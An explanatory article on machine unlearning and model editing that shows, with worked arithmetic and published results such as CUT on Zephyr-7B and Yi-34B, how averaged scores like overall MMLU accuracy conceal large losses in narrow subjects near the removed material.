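# How average scores hide narrow capability losses in machine unlearning and model editing

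## Unlearning, editing and data filtering, and how they are scored

Machine unlearning modifies a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never seen a chosen part of its training data. Model editing changes particular facts that a model has stored, usually by altering a small share of its weights, the numerical parameters adjusted in training. In data filtering, developers delete unwanted material before training begins. All three methods are meant to remove or change specific knowledge while leaving the rest as it was.

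Developers usually judge the outcome by two averages, one over questions about the removed material and one over questions about everything else. Both can look good when the outcome is bad. The second average covers so many questions that a few dozen new failures barely move it, so the model may lose a benign ability without much change in the score. The first average mixes questions the model can no longer answer with questions it still can, so a targeted ability may survive even when the score is low, and one intervention can produce both errors. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing hazardous biology and computer-security knowledge from Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, lowered its general-knowledge score only from 58.5% to 57.0% but cut its accuracy on virology questions by more than half.

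### What the interventions are for

Privacy law was the original motive for unlearning. Laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their personal data erased. *Data Augmentation Improves Machine Unlearning* (Falcao and Cordeiro, 2025) points out that deleting a record from a database does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. Lawsuits over books and code in training sets later added copyright as a motive. Li and colleagues instead wanted to keep language models from helping people build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Editing is mostly used to correct facts that are wrong or out of date.

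These purposes call for different kinds of forgetting. A privacy request covers particular records, but there is no such list for a hazard, so a developer has to remove a whole domain using only a limited sample of it. Li and colleagues therefore designed their method to work without access to the test questions. In editing, the editor specifies what the model should output in place of the old fact, whereas unlearning need not specify a replacement, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*.

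### How the interventions work

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. Training computes a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct output a low probability, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. Gradient ascent moves them in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set, a set of examples that represent the knowledge to be removed. In the version tested in *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), the loss for each question is the average negative log probability of the tokens (word fragments) in its answer, and the procedure maximises the mean loss over the forget set. This objective does not protect other knowledge, and the loss has no upper limit, so continued ascent can wreck the model. The usual remedy, gradient difference, adds a retain set of examples that represent everything the model should keep, and minimises the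 loss on the retain set minus the loss on the forget set. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this often fails to protect performance, because extreme gradients from the forget term can overwhelm the retain term.

Random labelling, a method mostly for image classifiers, keeps the normal direction of training but uses false labels. The developer gives every image in the forget set a random label and trains the network on these pairs, usually along with correctly labelled images from the retain set. This weakens the link between each image and its true label. A variant called SalUn updates only the weights that matter most for the forget set. Maini and colleagues also tried a rough counterpart for language models, training the model to answer forget-set questions with one of a hundred versions of "I do not know the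 answer". This teaches the model a new response but does not necessarily remove what it knew.

Representation misdirection acts on activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer of a network computes from a text. Li and colleagues introduced a form of it under the name Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT). They ran the original model on a prompt casting it as a novice in some hazardous subject and on another casting it as an expert, then subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones. The difference is a direction that stands for not having the expertise. Training pulls the activations on hazardous text away from their original position along that direction, and a second term penalises any movement of the activations on harmless text. For hazardous biology text they used papers from PubMed, and for harmless text Wikipedia articles. The later version, Representation Misdirection for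 Unlearning (RMU), drops the contrast between novice and expert and pulls all hazardous text toward a single random vector. It minimises the average of

‖h(f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(r) − h₀(r)‖²

where f is a forget text and r a retain text, h gives the activations of the model in training and h₀ those of the original, u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push, and α sets the weight on preservation.

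Locate-and-edit methods look for where a model stores a fact and rewrite it there. The best-known is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published in 2022. To locate a fact about a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, they corrupted the subject's name in a prompt, restored the network's internal activations piece by piece, and looked for the pieces that brought back the right answer. These clustered in the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network. ROME treats a weight matrix in one of these layers as a lookup table, in which a vector for the subject (the key) retrieves a vector that carries facts about it (the value). It computes a value that would make the model place the tower in Rome, then adds a correction to the matrix so that the tower's key retrieves the new value, while changing what the keys of ordinary text retrieve as little as possible.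 MEMIT, from the same group, spreads such corrections over several layers and can write thousands of facts in one operation. Some researchers use editing for unlearning by replacing the fact with a refusal or an empty answer. Edits are scored on measures such as locality, the share of unrelated prompts whose answers stay unchanged.

To filter data, developers screen documents with keyword lists or a classifier before training, discard the ones that match, and train the model on the rest. In 2021, Helen Ngo and colleagues proposed a filter that decides whether to discard a document using the probability that a language model assigns to harmful phrases after it. The same two errors occur with filtering, because a filter that is too broad discards benign documents along with hazardous ones, while one that is too narrow leaves enough fragments to learn from. Li and colleagues also object that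 users can restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small dataset. Filtering also makes collateral loss harder to measure, since developers have no model trained on the unfiltered data to compare with unless they pay for a second training run.

### Accuracy, and accuracy compared with what

Forget accuracy is the share of forget-set examples that the model gets right after the intervention, and retain accuracy is the same share on the retain set. Both sets come from the training data, so neither score measures how well the model handles new examples. Test accuracy does, because it uses examples held out from training. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, report test accuracy separately for images from the forgotten classes and images from the remaining classes. Evaluators of large language models seldom have the relevant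 training examples, so they use question sets instead. Accuracy on questions about the removed topic replaces forget accuracy, and accuracy on a general exam replaces both retain and test accuracy.

These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. The easy choice is the original model, and comparing the updated model with it shows how much the intervention changed. To judge how much should have changed, evaluators need the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) gives the standard definition of unlearning: the updated model should behave as if it had never trained on the forget set. Exact unlearning achieves this by retraining. SISA reduces the computation needed by splitting the training data into shards, so that a deletion requires retraining only on the shard that held the record.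 The methods described above are all approximate, except filtering, which in effect produces the retrained reference directly if the filter catches everything it should.

Whether an unlearning method has succeeded depends on what it is compared with. Falcao and Cordeiro removed a random tenth of the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and retrained a network on the rest. Their table gives the retrained network an "unlearning accuracy" of 5.2%. Their text defines this as accuracy on the forget set (the removed images), but the figure makes sense only as an error rate. The same network scored 94.4% on test images, and it had not been trained on the removed images either. The right forget accuracy in this experiment was therefore about 95%, and a method that drove it to zero would have failed badly. If an entire class such as ships is removed instead,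 the retrained network never learns to output "ship", so the right forget accuracy is about zero.

Similarly, a language model can give a fluent wrong answer about something it never learned. In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) show two models' answers to a question about the parents of an invented author. The original model correctly gives a florist and a game developer. The retrained model, which was never trained on this author, gives a doctor and a military officer. An unlearned model that produces gibberish on the same question has therefore moved away from the retrained reference model, even though its forget score is excellent.

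Retraining a reference model without the forget set is quick for a small image classifier. Falcao and Cordeiro did it in about 51 minutes on one graphics card, compared with under 4 minutes for unlearning by random labelling. For a large language model, it would mean repeating a pretraining run over trillions of tokens for every removal request. The forget set also has no clear boundary, because nobody can readily list which documents in a web-scale corpus taught the model a given subject. The full retain set is often unavailable because of storage, privacy or access limits, so Wang and colleagues approximate it with text close to the forgotten topic plus general text. Even when retraining is possible, it doesn't give a unique reference, since two retrained models that differ only in their random seed can give different probabilities to the same answer.

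### The benchmarks

Four benchmarks recur in this literature.

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of 4,157 four-option questions, with 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on computer security and 412 on chemistry. Li and colleagues wrote the questions to test knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge, without including the most sensitive material. A low score is therefore meant to indicate that a model also lacks the hazardous knowledge.

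MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that covers 57 subjects, including virology, college biology and computer security. Unlearning researchers use a model's overall accuracy on MMLU as the standard measure of how well an intervention has preserved the model's other capabilities.

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) contains 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, and a model must forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. Its four test sets cover the forgotten authors, the other invented authors, real authors and general world facts, in order of increasing distance from the removed material.

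*MUSE* (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation; Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests how well unlearning methods make a model forget either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. It scores verbatim recall of the text, factual knowledge from it, signs that the model was trained on it, performance on retained material, and how well the method handles larger and repeated unlearning requests.

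TOFU and MUSE avoid the problem of the missing reference model by using knowledge that the base model lacks. TOFU uses invented authors, and MUSE uses base models that had not seen its news articles or books. In both benchmarks, researchers fine-tune the base model on this material, so a reference model requires only a second, short fine-tuning run on the retain set. This setup is less realistic, because a network may not store knowledge from a brief fine-tuning run in the same way as knowledge from pretraining.

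WMDP has no such reference, and its users aim for 25%, the score expected from random guessing. That target may be too low. A model that had never read the hazardous papers could still beat chance by reasoning from ordinary biology. If so, a score of 25% would mean that the model had lost some ordinary biology too. Researchers still use this target. In November 2026, Shkabrii and colleagues reported that their method lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's score on the computer-security part of WMDP from 53.0% to 27.6%, while its MMLU score fell by 0.2 points. The method weakens the statistical link between a model's internal representations and the next word of the text to be forgotten.

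### Reading a results table

The MUSE results for news articles follow the usual layout and, helpfully, include a separate row for the reference. These are five of the rows that Lee and colleagues report.

| Model | Verbatim recall, removed articles | Knowledge, removed articles | Privacy leakage | Knowledge, retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
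| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain-set loss | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for departing from the original's outputs on the retain set | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |

The first column measures how much the model's continuation of a removed article's opening overlaps with the real text. The second uses the same overlap measure on answers to questions about those articles. Lower is better in both, but only down to the reference score. The retrained model scores 33.1 on questions about articles it was not trained on, because some answers are guessable and some words overlap by chance. Privacy leakage compares the unlearned model with the reference on how well an attacker can tell removed articles from articles that were never in training. The goal is zero. A large negative value means that the removed text is still too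 familiar to the model, and a large positive value means that it is too unfamiliar. In the last column, higher is better.

Plain gradient ascent has perfect forgetting scores but has obviously destroyed the model. The fourth row is easier to misread, because its knowledge score of 31.0 is within about two points of the reference. A model could average 31.0 by answering every question about the removed articles as poorly as the reference does, or by answering a good part of them as well as the original did and outputting nonsense for the rest. The last column, for the retained articles, is ambiguous in the same way. The fifth row keeps 44.8 of the original 55.2, a loss of about a fifth, and the score would be the same whether every answer had become slightly worse or the model had lost a fifth of the answers outright.

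Tables for WMDP are less informative. A typical one has a column each for the biology and computer-security questions, one for MMLU, and often one for MT-Bench, a conversation test in which another language model grades the replies. After CUT, Zephyr-7B's score falls from 65.5% to 29.3% on biology, from 42.9% to 24.9% on computer security, from 58.5% to 57.0% on MMLU, and from 7.33 to 7.20 on MT-Bench. The table has no row for a retrained model, and its MMLU column combines 57 subjects into one number.

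## How an average hides a narrow loss

The overall MMLU score averages 57 subjects of very unequal size. Each subject is a stratum, a defined part of the test set, and is weighted by its share of the questions. EvalScope's *MMLU* page, part of the manual for a model-testing toolkit, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU* page both list 14,042 questions. Professional law has 1,534 of them (10.9%), while virology has 166 (1.18%) and computer security has 100 (0.71%). A model can therefore lose all its knowledge of both virology and computer security while its overall score falls by less than a point.

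### The dilution formula

Suppose a test has K strata with weights w₁ to w_K, which add up to 1. An intervention changes accuracy on stratum k by Δ_k percentage points. Overall accuracy A then changes by

ΔA = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + w_KΔ_K

Now suppose a developer accepts any model whose overall accuracy falls by no more than e points. If accuracy on the other strata stays the same, the largest loss in stratum j that still passes is

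e / w_j

If the average score may fall by one point, the allowed drop in one subject alone is 9 points in professional law, 85 in virology and 140 in computer security. A subject's score can't fall by more than 100 points, so a model could get every computer-security question wrong and still pass.

Gains elsewhere raise the limit. If accuracy on the rest of the test rises by an average of g points, the permitted loss becomes

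(e + (1 − w_j)g) / w_j

A tiny gain across the other subjects can offset a large loss in one. If a model answers 49 fewer virology questions correctly and 49 more elsewhere, its overall score stays the same. Its virology accuracy drops by 29.5 points, while its accuracy on the other 13,876 questions rises by only 0.35 points. Some of that rise may be luck, since a model that guesses on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time.

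Evaluators can also average the 57 subject scores, which gives each subject a weight of 1/57, or 1.75%. This protects the small subjects better, but a one-point tolerance still permits a 57-point loss in any one subject.

The same arithmetic applies to scores on the material a model is meant to forget. One of the six categories of biology questions in WMDP, on expanding access to dangerous pathogens, makes up a tenth of the total. After CUT, Zephyr-7B scored 29.3% on the whole set. It may have scored slightly above the guessing rate of 25% in every category. But a model that guessed on nine tenths of the questions and kept Zephyr's original 65.5% accuracy on the remaining tenth would score almost the same, 29.1%.

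### What CUT did to individual subjects

In 2024, Li and colleagues published separate MMLU scores for the four subjects closest to the material they had removed. They ran CUT on Zephyr-7B and the chat model Yi-34B. The scores are percentages.

| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
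| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| All 57 subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |

These results are for CUT only. RMU replaced CUT in April 2024 and has its own figures, although the developers described its performance as similar in code notes copied on Ecosyste.ms.

On Zephyr-7B, the virology score fell by 29.5 points, far more than sampling error on 166 questions could explain, and the computer security score fell by 13. Multiplying each fall by the subject's share of MMLU's questions gives 0.35 and 0.09 points, so the two subjects account for about 0.44 of the 1.5 points MMLU lost. If every subject counts equally, they account for 0.75 points.

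If every question has equal weight, a 1.5-point fall in the overall score is a net loss of about 210 correct answers. Virology and computer security account for 62 of these, and college biology and college computer science for another 4. The other 53 subjects account for the remaining 145 or so, but the overall score doesn't show whether that loss is spread thinly, at roughly one question in a hundred, or concentrated in a few subjects such as anatomy or medical genetics.

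Yi-34B suffered wider damage. Its score fell by 38 points in computer security, 15 in college computer science, and 6 in college biology. The overall score reflected this greater damage by falling 3.9 points, but virology and computer security account for only about 0.6 of those points. A reader who saw only the overall drop could not tell that the model had lost almost half its accuracy on computer security.

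Which method looks best depends on the score used. Li and colleagues compared CUT on Zephyr-7B with three older unlearning methods, LLMU, SCRUB and SSD. CUT did the least damage to overall MMLU accuracy, leaving it at 57.0%, against 51.9% for SCRUB, 45.2% for LLMU and 41.5% for SSD. But it did the most damage on virology, where accuracy was 22.9% after CUT and 40% to 41% after each of the older methods. The older methods also removed much less of the hazardous biology knowledge, so their higher virology scores do not make them better methods. CUT scored higher overall because its damage was concentrated, while the older methods did diffuse damage, which lowers an average more.

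A smaller experiment in the same paper used MMLU subjects as the material to forget. Li and colleagues removed physics, economics or law from Zephyr-7B and measured accuracy on a related subject that the model was supposed to retain. Judged by overall MMLU accuracy, removing physics and removing economics did similar damage, with losses of 2.0 and 2.5 points. But mathematics, the subject paired with physics, lost only 1.1 points, while econometrics, paired with economics, lost 8.8. Removing law cut jurisprudence from 71.3% to 32.4% and overall accuracy from 58.6% to 50.8%. This larger overall drop is hard to interpret because the overall score includes the law questions that the model was meant to fail. Jurisprudence, with 108 questions, accounted for only about 0.3 of the 7.8 points.

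### Correcting for guessing

Raw accuracy understates how much a model has lost on a multiple-choice test, because a model that knows nothing still gets some questions right. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction p of the questions and guesses at random among m options on the rest. Its accuracy is

a = p + (1 − p)/m

and solving for p gives

p = (a − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

With four options, the estimated share of answers the model knows, p, is (a − 25)/75, where a is its accuracy in percent. Zephyr-7B's original virology score of 52.4% corresponds to knowing 36.5% of the answers. After CUT, it scored 22.9%, slightly below the guessing rate, so the estimate falls to zero. The virology score fell by 56% before correcting for guessing and by 100% after. Overall MMLU accuracy fell by 2.6% before the correction and about 4.5% after.

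The next table shows the share of above-chance accuracy that CUT removed from each model, calculated from the scores Li and colleagues report.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (target) | 89.4% | 88.5% |
| MMLU virology | 100% | 91.5% |
| WMDP computer security (target) | 100% | 79.8% |
| MMLU computer security | 34.2% | 64.4% |
| MMLU college computer science | 12.0% | 35.7% |
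| MMLU college biology | 1.7% | 10.0% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 4.5% | 8.1% |

On both models, CUT reduced performance in introductory virology at least as much as in the hazardous biology it was meant to remove. A developer might accept this loss, but the overall score doesn't show it. CUT was more selective in computer security, where it removed all of Zephyr-7B's above-chance accuracy on the WMDP questions and about a third of its above-chance accuracy on the MMLU questions.

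Guessing makes the dilution worse, because a model that knows nothing about a subject still scores at chance. Zephyr-7B's score could fall by only about 27 points in virology and 38 in computer security before reaching chance. Multiplied by the subjects' weights, those drops would lower the MMLU average by 0.32 and 0.27 points. Zephyr-7B could therefore have lost everything it knew in both subjects, and its MMLU score would have fallen by about 0.6 points.

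The correction simplifies how models answer questions. A model that can rule out two wrong options will beat chance even if it can't identify the correct one, and a damaged model may pick the same letter every time, so its score depends on how often that letter is correct. The corrected figures are therefore estimates of a model's knowledge, but they are closer to the truth than raw accuracy when a score is near 25%.

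### Composite scores

Researchers also combine scores in ways other than the ordinary mean, and some of these reveal a narrow loss better than others. The table below uses invented numbers for a test with four equally weighted subjects. The retrained reference scores 60% in each subject. Model A has lost 5 points in every subject. Model B has lost 20 points in virology and none in the other subjects. Model C has lost 35 points in virology and gained 5 in every other subject.

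| | Reference | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 60 | 55 | 60 | 65 |
| Chemistry | 60 | 55 | 60 | 65 |
| Law | 60 | 55 | 60 | 65 |
| Virology | 60 | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Harmonic mean | 60 | 55 | 53.3 | 46.4 |
| Root mean square | 60 | 55 | 55.7 | 57.7 |
| Average Gap | 0 | 5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Minimum | 60 | 55 | 40 | 25 |

The arithmetic mean is the same for all three models. The harmonic mean (the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals) gives more weight to low scores, so it falls as the damage becomes more concentrated. The root mean square (the square root of the average squared score) gives more weight to high scores, so it ranks model C, the most lopsided, above model A.

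Average Gap is the mean absolute difference from the retrained reference. It ignores the sign of each difference, so model C's gains cannot cancel its loss, but it does not distinguish model A from model B. Of the five measures, only the minimum shows the full size of the worst loss.

With more subjects, the harmonic mean loses most of its advantage. If a test has 57 equally weighted subjects at 60% and one of them falls to 25%, the arithmetic mean drops to 59.4%, the harmonic mean to 58.6%, and the minimum to 25%.

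The minimum depends on a single stratum, which may be small and therefore noisy, and it can miss damage if some other subject was already weak. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, which introduced MMLU, reported that the models of the time were close to guessing on morality and law. For such a model, the minimum is near 25% before any unlearning, so its virology score could collapse without lowering the minimum much. Evaluators can catch such a collapse by looking for the largest fall from the baseline instead of the lowest score.

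The right composite also depends on whether high or low scores are good. The harmonic mean is pulled toward the lowest scores, so it reveals a weak subject when high scores are good. When low scores are good, as with accuracy on hazardous questions, it hides a failure. The root mean square is pulled toward the highest scores, so it has the opposite effect.

Two papers that test the same three Llama models on TOFU show how much the choice of average matters. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the harmonic mean of a forgetting score and a utility score, each of which is itself a harmonic mean of several measures. The original models, which have forgotten nothing, score between 0.02 and 0.16 out of 1. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines similar measures with a root mean square. On its scale, the original models score between 5.2 and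 5.6, well over half of the 8.45 that the best unlearned Llama model reaches.

*UnlearningSoup* reports a starker case. Weighted gradient ascent, which puts less emphasis on text the model has already forgotten, raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's composite from 5.57 to 8.21. Yang and colleagues also had a language model grade the answers to questions about the forgotten authors for fluency, relevance, hallucination and correctness, and that grade fell from 6.25 to 0.37. The model's composite is still among the better results, although its answers to those questions are close to worthless.

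Harmonic means can also hide large differences. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, gradient difference and weighted gradient ascent both get a composite score of 0.49 when the 8-billion-parameter model must forget 5% of the authors. Weighted gradient ascent keeps a utility of 0.74, compared with 0.62 for gradient difference, but forgets slightly less. The paper reports both components beside the composite, so readers can see the trade-off.

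Average Gap comes from image classification. Falcao and Cordeiro average a model's gaps from the reference on four measures: error on the forget set, accuracy on the retained images, accuracy on test images, and the result of a membership inference attack, which predicts whether an image was in the training data. They use a single value to make methods easier to compare and to avoid relying on any one measure. Under one scheme for randomly altering the training images, SalUn and plain fine-tuning on the retained images have almost the same Average Gap on CIFAR-10, 2.15 and 2.20. But SalUn's accuracy on the retained images is 2.6 points from the reference, while fine-tuning's is 1.1 points from it. Each measure is also an average over all ten classes, so Average Gap dilutes damage to one class twice, first within each measure and then across the four.

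### Pooled scores in recent papers

Papers from 2026 still report these averages. *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) blocks questions without changing the model's weights. Its system sorts the forget set into clusters of similar questions, has a language model write a refusal rule for each cluster, and refuses new questions that match a rule. To detect collateral damage, Pan and Wang pool the questions from all 57 MMLU subjects. With Qwen3-14B, the system refuses 96.0% of WMDP's biology questions, 94.3% of its computer-security questions and 3.3% of the pooled MMLU questions.

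A refusal rate of 3.3% amounts to about 460 questions, and virology and computer security have only 266 between them, so the filter could be refusing every question in both subjects. The rules are supposed to separate hazardous questions from similar ones, which may prevent this. But a filter that works by similarity to hazardous topics is most likely to make mistakes in these subjects, and we can't tell from the pooled rate whether it does. We can't tell from the accuracy figures either. MMLU accuracy fell 1.6 points, from 74.7% to 73.1%, and failing all 266 questions would lower it by about 1.4 points if the model had previously answered them at its average rate.

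*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) leaves the same question open. Its method redirects a model's activations while it runs, and lowers Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's computer-security questions from 43.10% to 26.47%. MMLU accuracy falls from 58.90% to 58.05%. This 0.85-point drop is larger than computer security's entire weight in MMLU, so the result is consistent with the model having kept its ordinary security knowledge or lost all of it. *EvoMU* (2026) also measures general capability by overall MMLU accuracy after removing hazardous biology knowledge.

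Some papers combine the forget scores for biology and computer security. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports both scores and their unweighted average, which is 28.4% for RMU and 27.2% for the new method. Nearly all of that improvement comes from computer security, where the new method scores 2.2 points lower than RMU, compared with 0.3 points lower in biology.

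*UnlearningSoup* reports only a merged score for WMDP, the harmonic mean of the biology and computer security accuracies. The original Zephyr-7B scores 0.528, which matches the separate scores of 0.64 for biology and 0.45 for computer security in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*. A harmonic mean is closer to the lower score than an ordinary mean is, and because low scores are good here, it makes uneven unlearning look more complete. A model that had forgotten all its hazardous security knowledge and none of its hazardous biology would score 0.36, compared with 0.445 under an ordinary mean.

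Merging the two subjects' scores hides little in Yang and colleagues' results, because their unlearned models score between 25.9% and 29.0%, close to the 25% expected by chance. At 28.6%, for example, one subject could be at 25% and the other at about 33%, but a larger gap would require one of them to be below chance. A merged score close to 25% therefore limits how high either subject's score could be, but it gives no information about the categories within each subject.

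### Who left out the subject scores

In 2024, Li and colleagues published subject scores that showed CUT had lowered accuracy in virology and computer security. They also wrote in a figure caption that CUT "unlearns too much" and repeated in their conclusion that it reduces accuracy in closely related fields.

The losses were no longer visible when people quoted only the overall score. The Center for AI Safety, where several of the researchers worked, announced that CUT left accuracy on MMLU "nearly untouched". That fairly describes a fall of 1.5 points, but a reader who saw only the announcement would not have guessed that accuracy on virology had fallen to chance.

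Hendrycks and colleagues presented MMLU as a way to analyse models across many tasks and "to identify important shortcomings". According to Epoch AI's *MMLU* page, model reports often use the score as a headline indicator of general knowledge, but scores by discipline can reveal strengths and weaknesses. Those scores require no further testing, because anyone who runs the full test already has the model's answer to every question and knows the question's subject.

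Li and colleagues attribute the losses partly to their retain set, whose Wikipedia articles did not mark the boundary between hazardous and ordinary virology. They had also collected general-biology papers that might have marked it more clearly, but CUT worked better when the retain set was quite unlike the forget set, because training on similar text tended to restore the removed knowledge. They released the unused papers for others to try.

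## Why damage gathers near the removed material

CUT did its worst damage in virology and computer security, the two MMLU subjects closest to the material that Li and colleagues removed. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, give a mathematical reason to expect this pattern. They compare an unlearned model with the retrained reference one example at a time, and count an error as damage only if retraining would have avoided it. For some simple models, they prove that the damage is greatest on examples close to the forget set. They call this localized collateral forgetting.

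"Close" refers to the vectors that represent the examples inside the model. Multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results gives their inner product. If both vectors have length 1, the inner product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

In a small test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Dolgova and Stich removed the nines by gradient ascent and, separately, by random labelling. In both cases, accuracy fell furthest below the retrained model's on the digits whose representations were most like those of the nines.

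### Gradient ascent on one deleted example

Linear regression is the simplest case. The model predicts a number for an example by taking the inner product of the example's vector with a vector of weights, and its loss is the squared error. Call the deleted example x_f and the model's error on it r. One step of gradient ascent adds 2ηr·x_f to the weights, where η is the step size. The weights therefore move only in the direction of x_f, and the prediction for any other example x_q changes by

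2ηr⟨x_q, x_f⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. An example at right angles to x_f is unaffected.

The steps also compound, because each one multiplies the error on the deleted example by 1 + 2η‖x_f‖², and the next step is larger in proportion. After T steps, the expected squared error on a retained example exceeds the retrained model's by about

⟨x_q, x_f⟩² · σ² · [((1 + 2η‖x_f‖²)ᵀ − 1) / ‖x_f‖²]²

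where σ² is the variance of the noise in the data, and the T outside the inner parentheses is an exponent. The terms left out shrink as the dataset grows. Only the first factor depends on which retained example it is, so the damage is proportional to the square of the inner product. For vectors of length 1, a retained example at cosine 0.9 gets a factor of 0.81 and one at cosine 0.1 gets 0.01, so the first suffers 81 times the excess loss.

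With a step size of 0.05 and ten steps, the squared bracket is 2.54. The retrained model's expected squared error is about σ². Gradient ascent adds 2.06σ² to this error at cosine 0.9, roughly tripling it, and 0.025σ² at cosine 0.1, an increase of 2.5%. Ten more steps would make both increases about 13 times larger, but their ratio would still be 81.

An average over the retain set would show little of this damage, since most examples are far from any one deleted example. If the retained vectors pointed in random directions in a 64-dimensional space, their average squared cosine with x_f would be 1/64. The average loss would then rise by about 4% while the loss on an example at cosine 0.9 tripled. Real representations cluster, so the contrast will usually be smaller.

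### Random labels, and what fine-tuning repairs

For random labelling, Dolgova and Stich use logistic regression, which sorts examples into two classes. The inner product of the weights with an example is now a logit, which the model converts into a probability. A logit of 0 means even odds.

Training on the deleted examples with random labels again moves the weights only in the directions of those examples. All the vectors that can be built by scaling and adding the deleted examples form their span. Any other example splits into a part inside the span, called its projection, and a part at right angles to it, and only the projection matters. Leaving out weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks all the weights, the result for a retained example is

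unlearned logit − retrained logit = α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂ + … + α_mΔ_m

Here Δᵢ is the change unlearning makes to the logit of the i-th deleted example, and the α's are the coefficients that express the projection as a linear combination of the m deleted examples. With one deleted example, α is ⟨x_q, x_f⟩/⟨x_f, x_f⟩, which is again the cosine if both vectors have length 1. The proof assumes the model has at least as many features as training examples, so that it can fit every example exactly.

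With weight decay and enough training on random labels alone, every logit drifts to 0. Even when it runs to completion, random labelling therefore approaches a model that gives every class the same probability, rather than the retrained reference.

Developers usually try to prevent this damage by also training on retained data with the correct labels. Dolgova and Stich prove that this training can fully repair the retained examples and still leave errors on new examples nearby. Suppose the only retained example is the vector (1, 0), with a logit of 2, and the deleted example is (0.6, 0.8). A model retrained on only the retained example, with the smallest weights that fit it, has weights (2, 0). It gives the deleted example a logit of 1.2, because the two examples are somewhat alike, and a new example halfway between them a logit of 1.6.

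The unlearned model also has a logit of 2 on the retained example. But random labels average out to even odds, so its logit is 0 on the deleted example and 1 on the new one. It therefore gives the new example a probability of 73%, compared with 83% from the retrained model. More fine-tuning on the retained example would not help, because the model already fits it exactly. In general, the error on a new example equals the retrained model's logit for the part of it that comes from deleted examples. Retained training examples have no such part, so they show no error.

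If this holds in practice, high retain accuracy is weak evidence that a model has kept its abilities near the forget set, because evaluators measure retain accuracy on the examples that fine-tuning repairs.

### The CIFAR-100 experiment

Dolgova and Stich tested these predictions on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes with 500 training images each. They trained ResNet-56, an image classifier, and then removed half of the couch images. This is harder than removing a whole class, because the network must still recognise the other 250. They ran seven methods five times each, including their own, local teacher distillation, and retrained a reference network without the deleted images.

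The table gives the mean results, with accuracy in percent. A lower Average Gap means closer agreement with the reference. AMUN stands for Adversarial Machine Unlearning.

| Method | Average Gap | All retained images | Retained couches | Deleted couches | Test couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Local teacher distillation | 2.4 | 99.4 | 97.4 | 53.4 | 43.0 |
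| Influence Unlearning | 6.6 | 99.6 | 74.6 | 70.6 | 32.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.7 | 98.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 |
| SalUn | 10.6 | 94.3 | 81.2 | 67.2 | 43.0 |
| Random labels | 12.2 | 94.6 | 88.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 |
| AMUN | 13.0 | 94.3 | 87.0 | 67.4 | 54.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 21.2 | 94.1 | 95.2 | 79.0 | 58.6 |

Influence Unlearning estimates how the weights would have differed without the deleted examples and shifts them by that amount. It came second on Average Gap, and its accuracy on the retained images was 99.6%, close to the reference's 99.9%. But it recognised only 74.6% of the retained couches, against 99.7% for the reference, and 32.0% of the test couches, against 49.6%. Couches make up 0.5% of the retained images, so by the dilution formula, losing 25 points on them lowers accuracy on the retained images by only 0.13 points.

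Influence Unlearning and gradient ascent have the best Average Gaps of the six established methods and the worst results on retained couches. After either method, the network recognises deleted and retained couches about equally often, whereas the retrained network's accuracy on the two groups differs by 52 points. Both methods seem to have weakened the couch class as a whole, leaving accuracy too high on the deleted images and too low on the retained ones.

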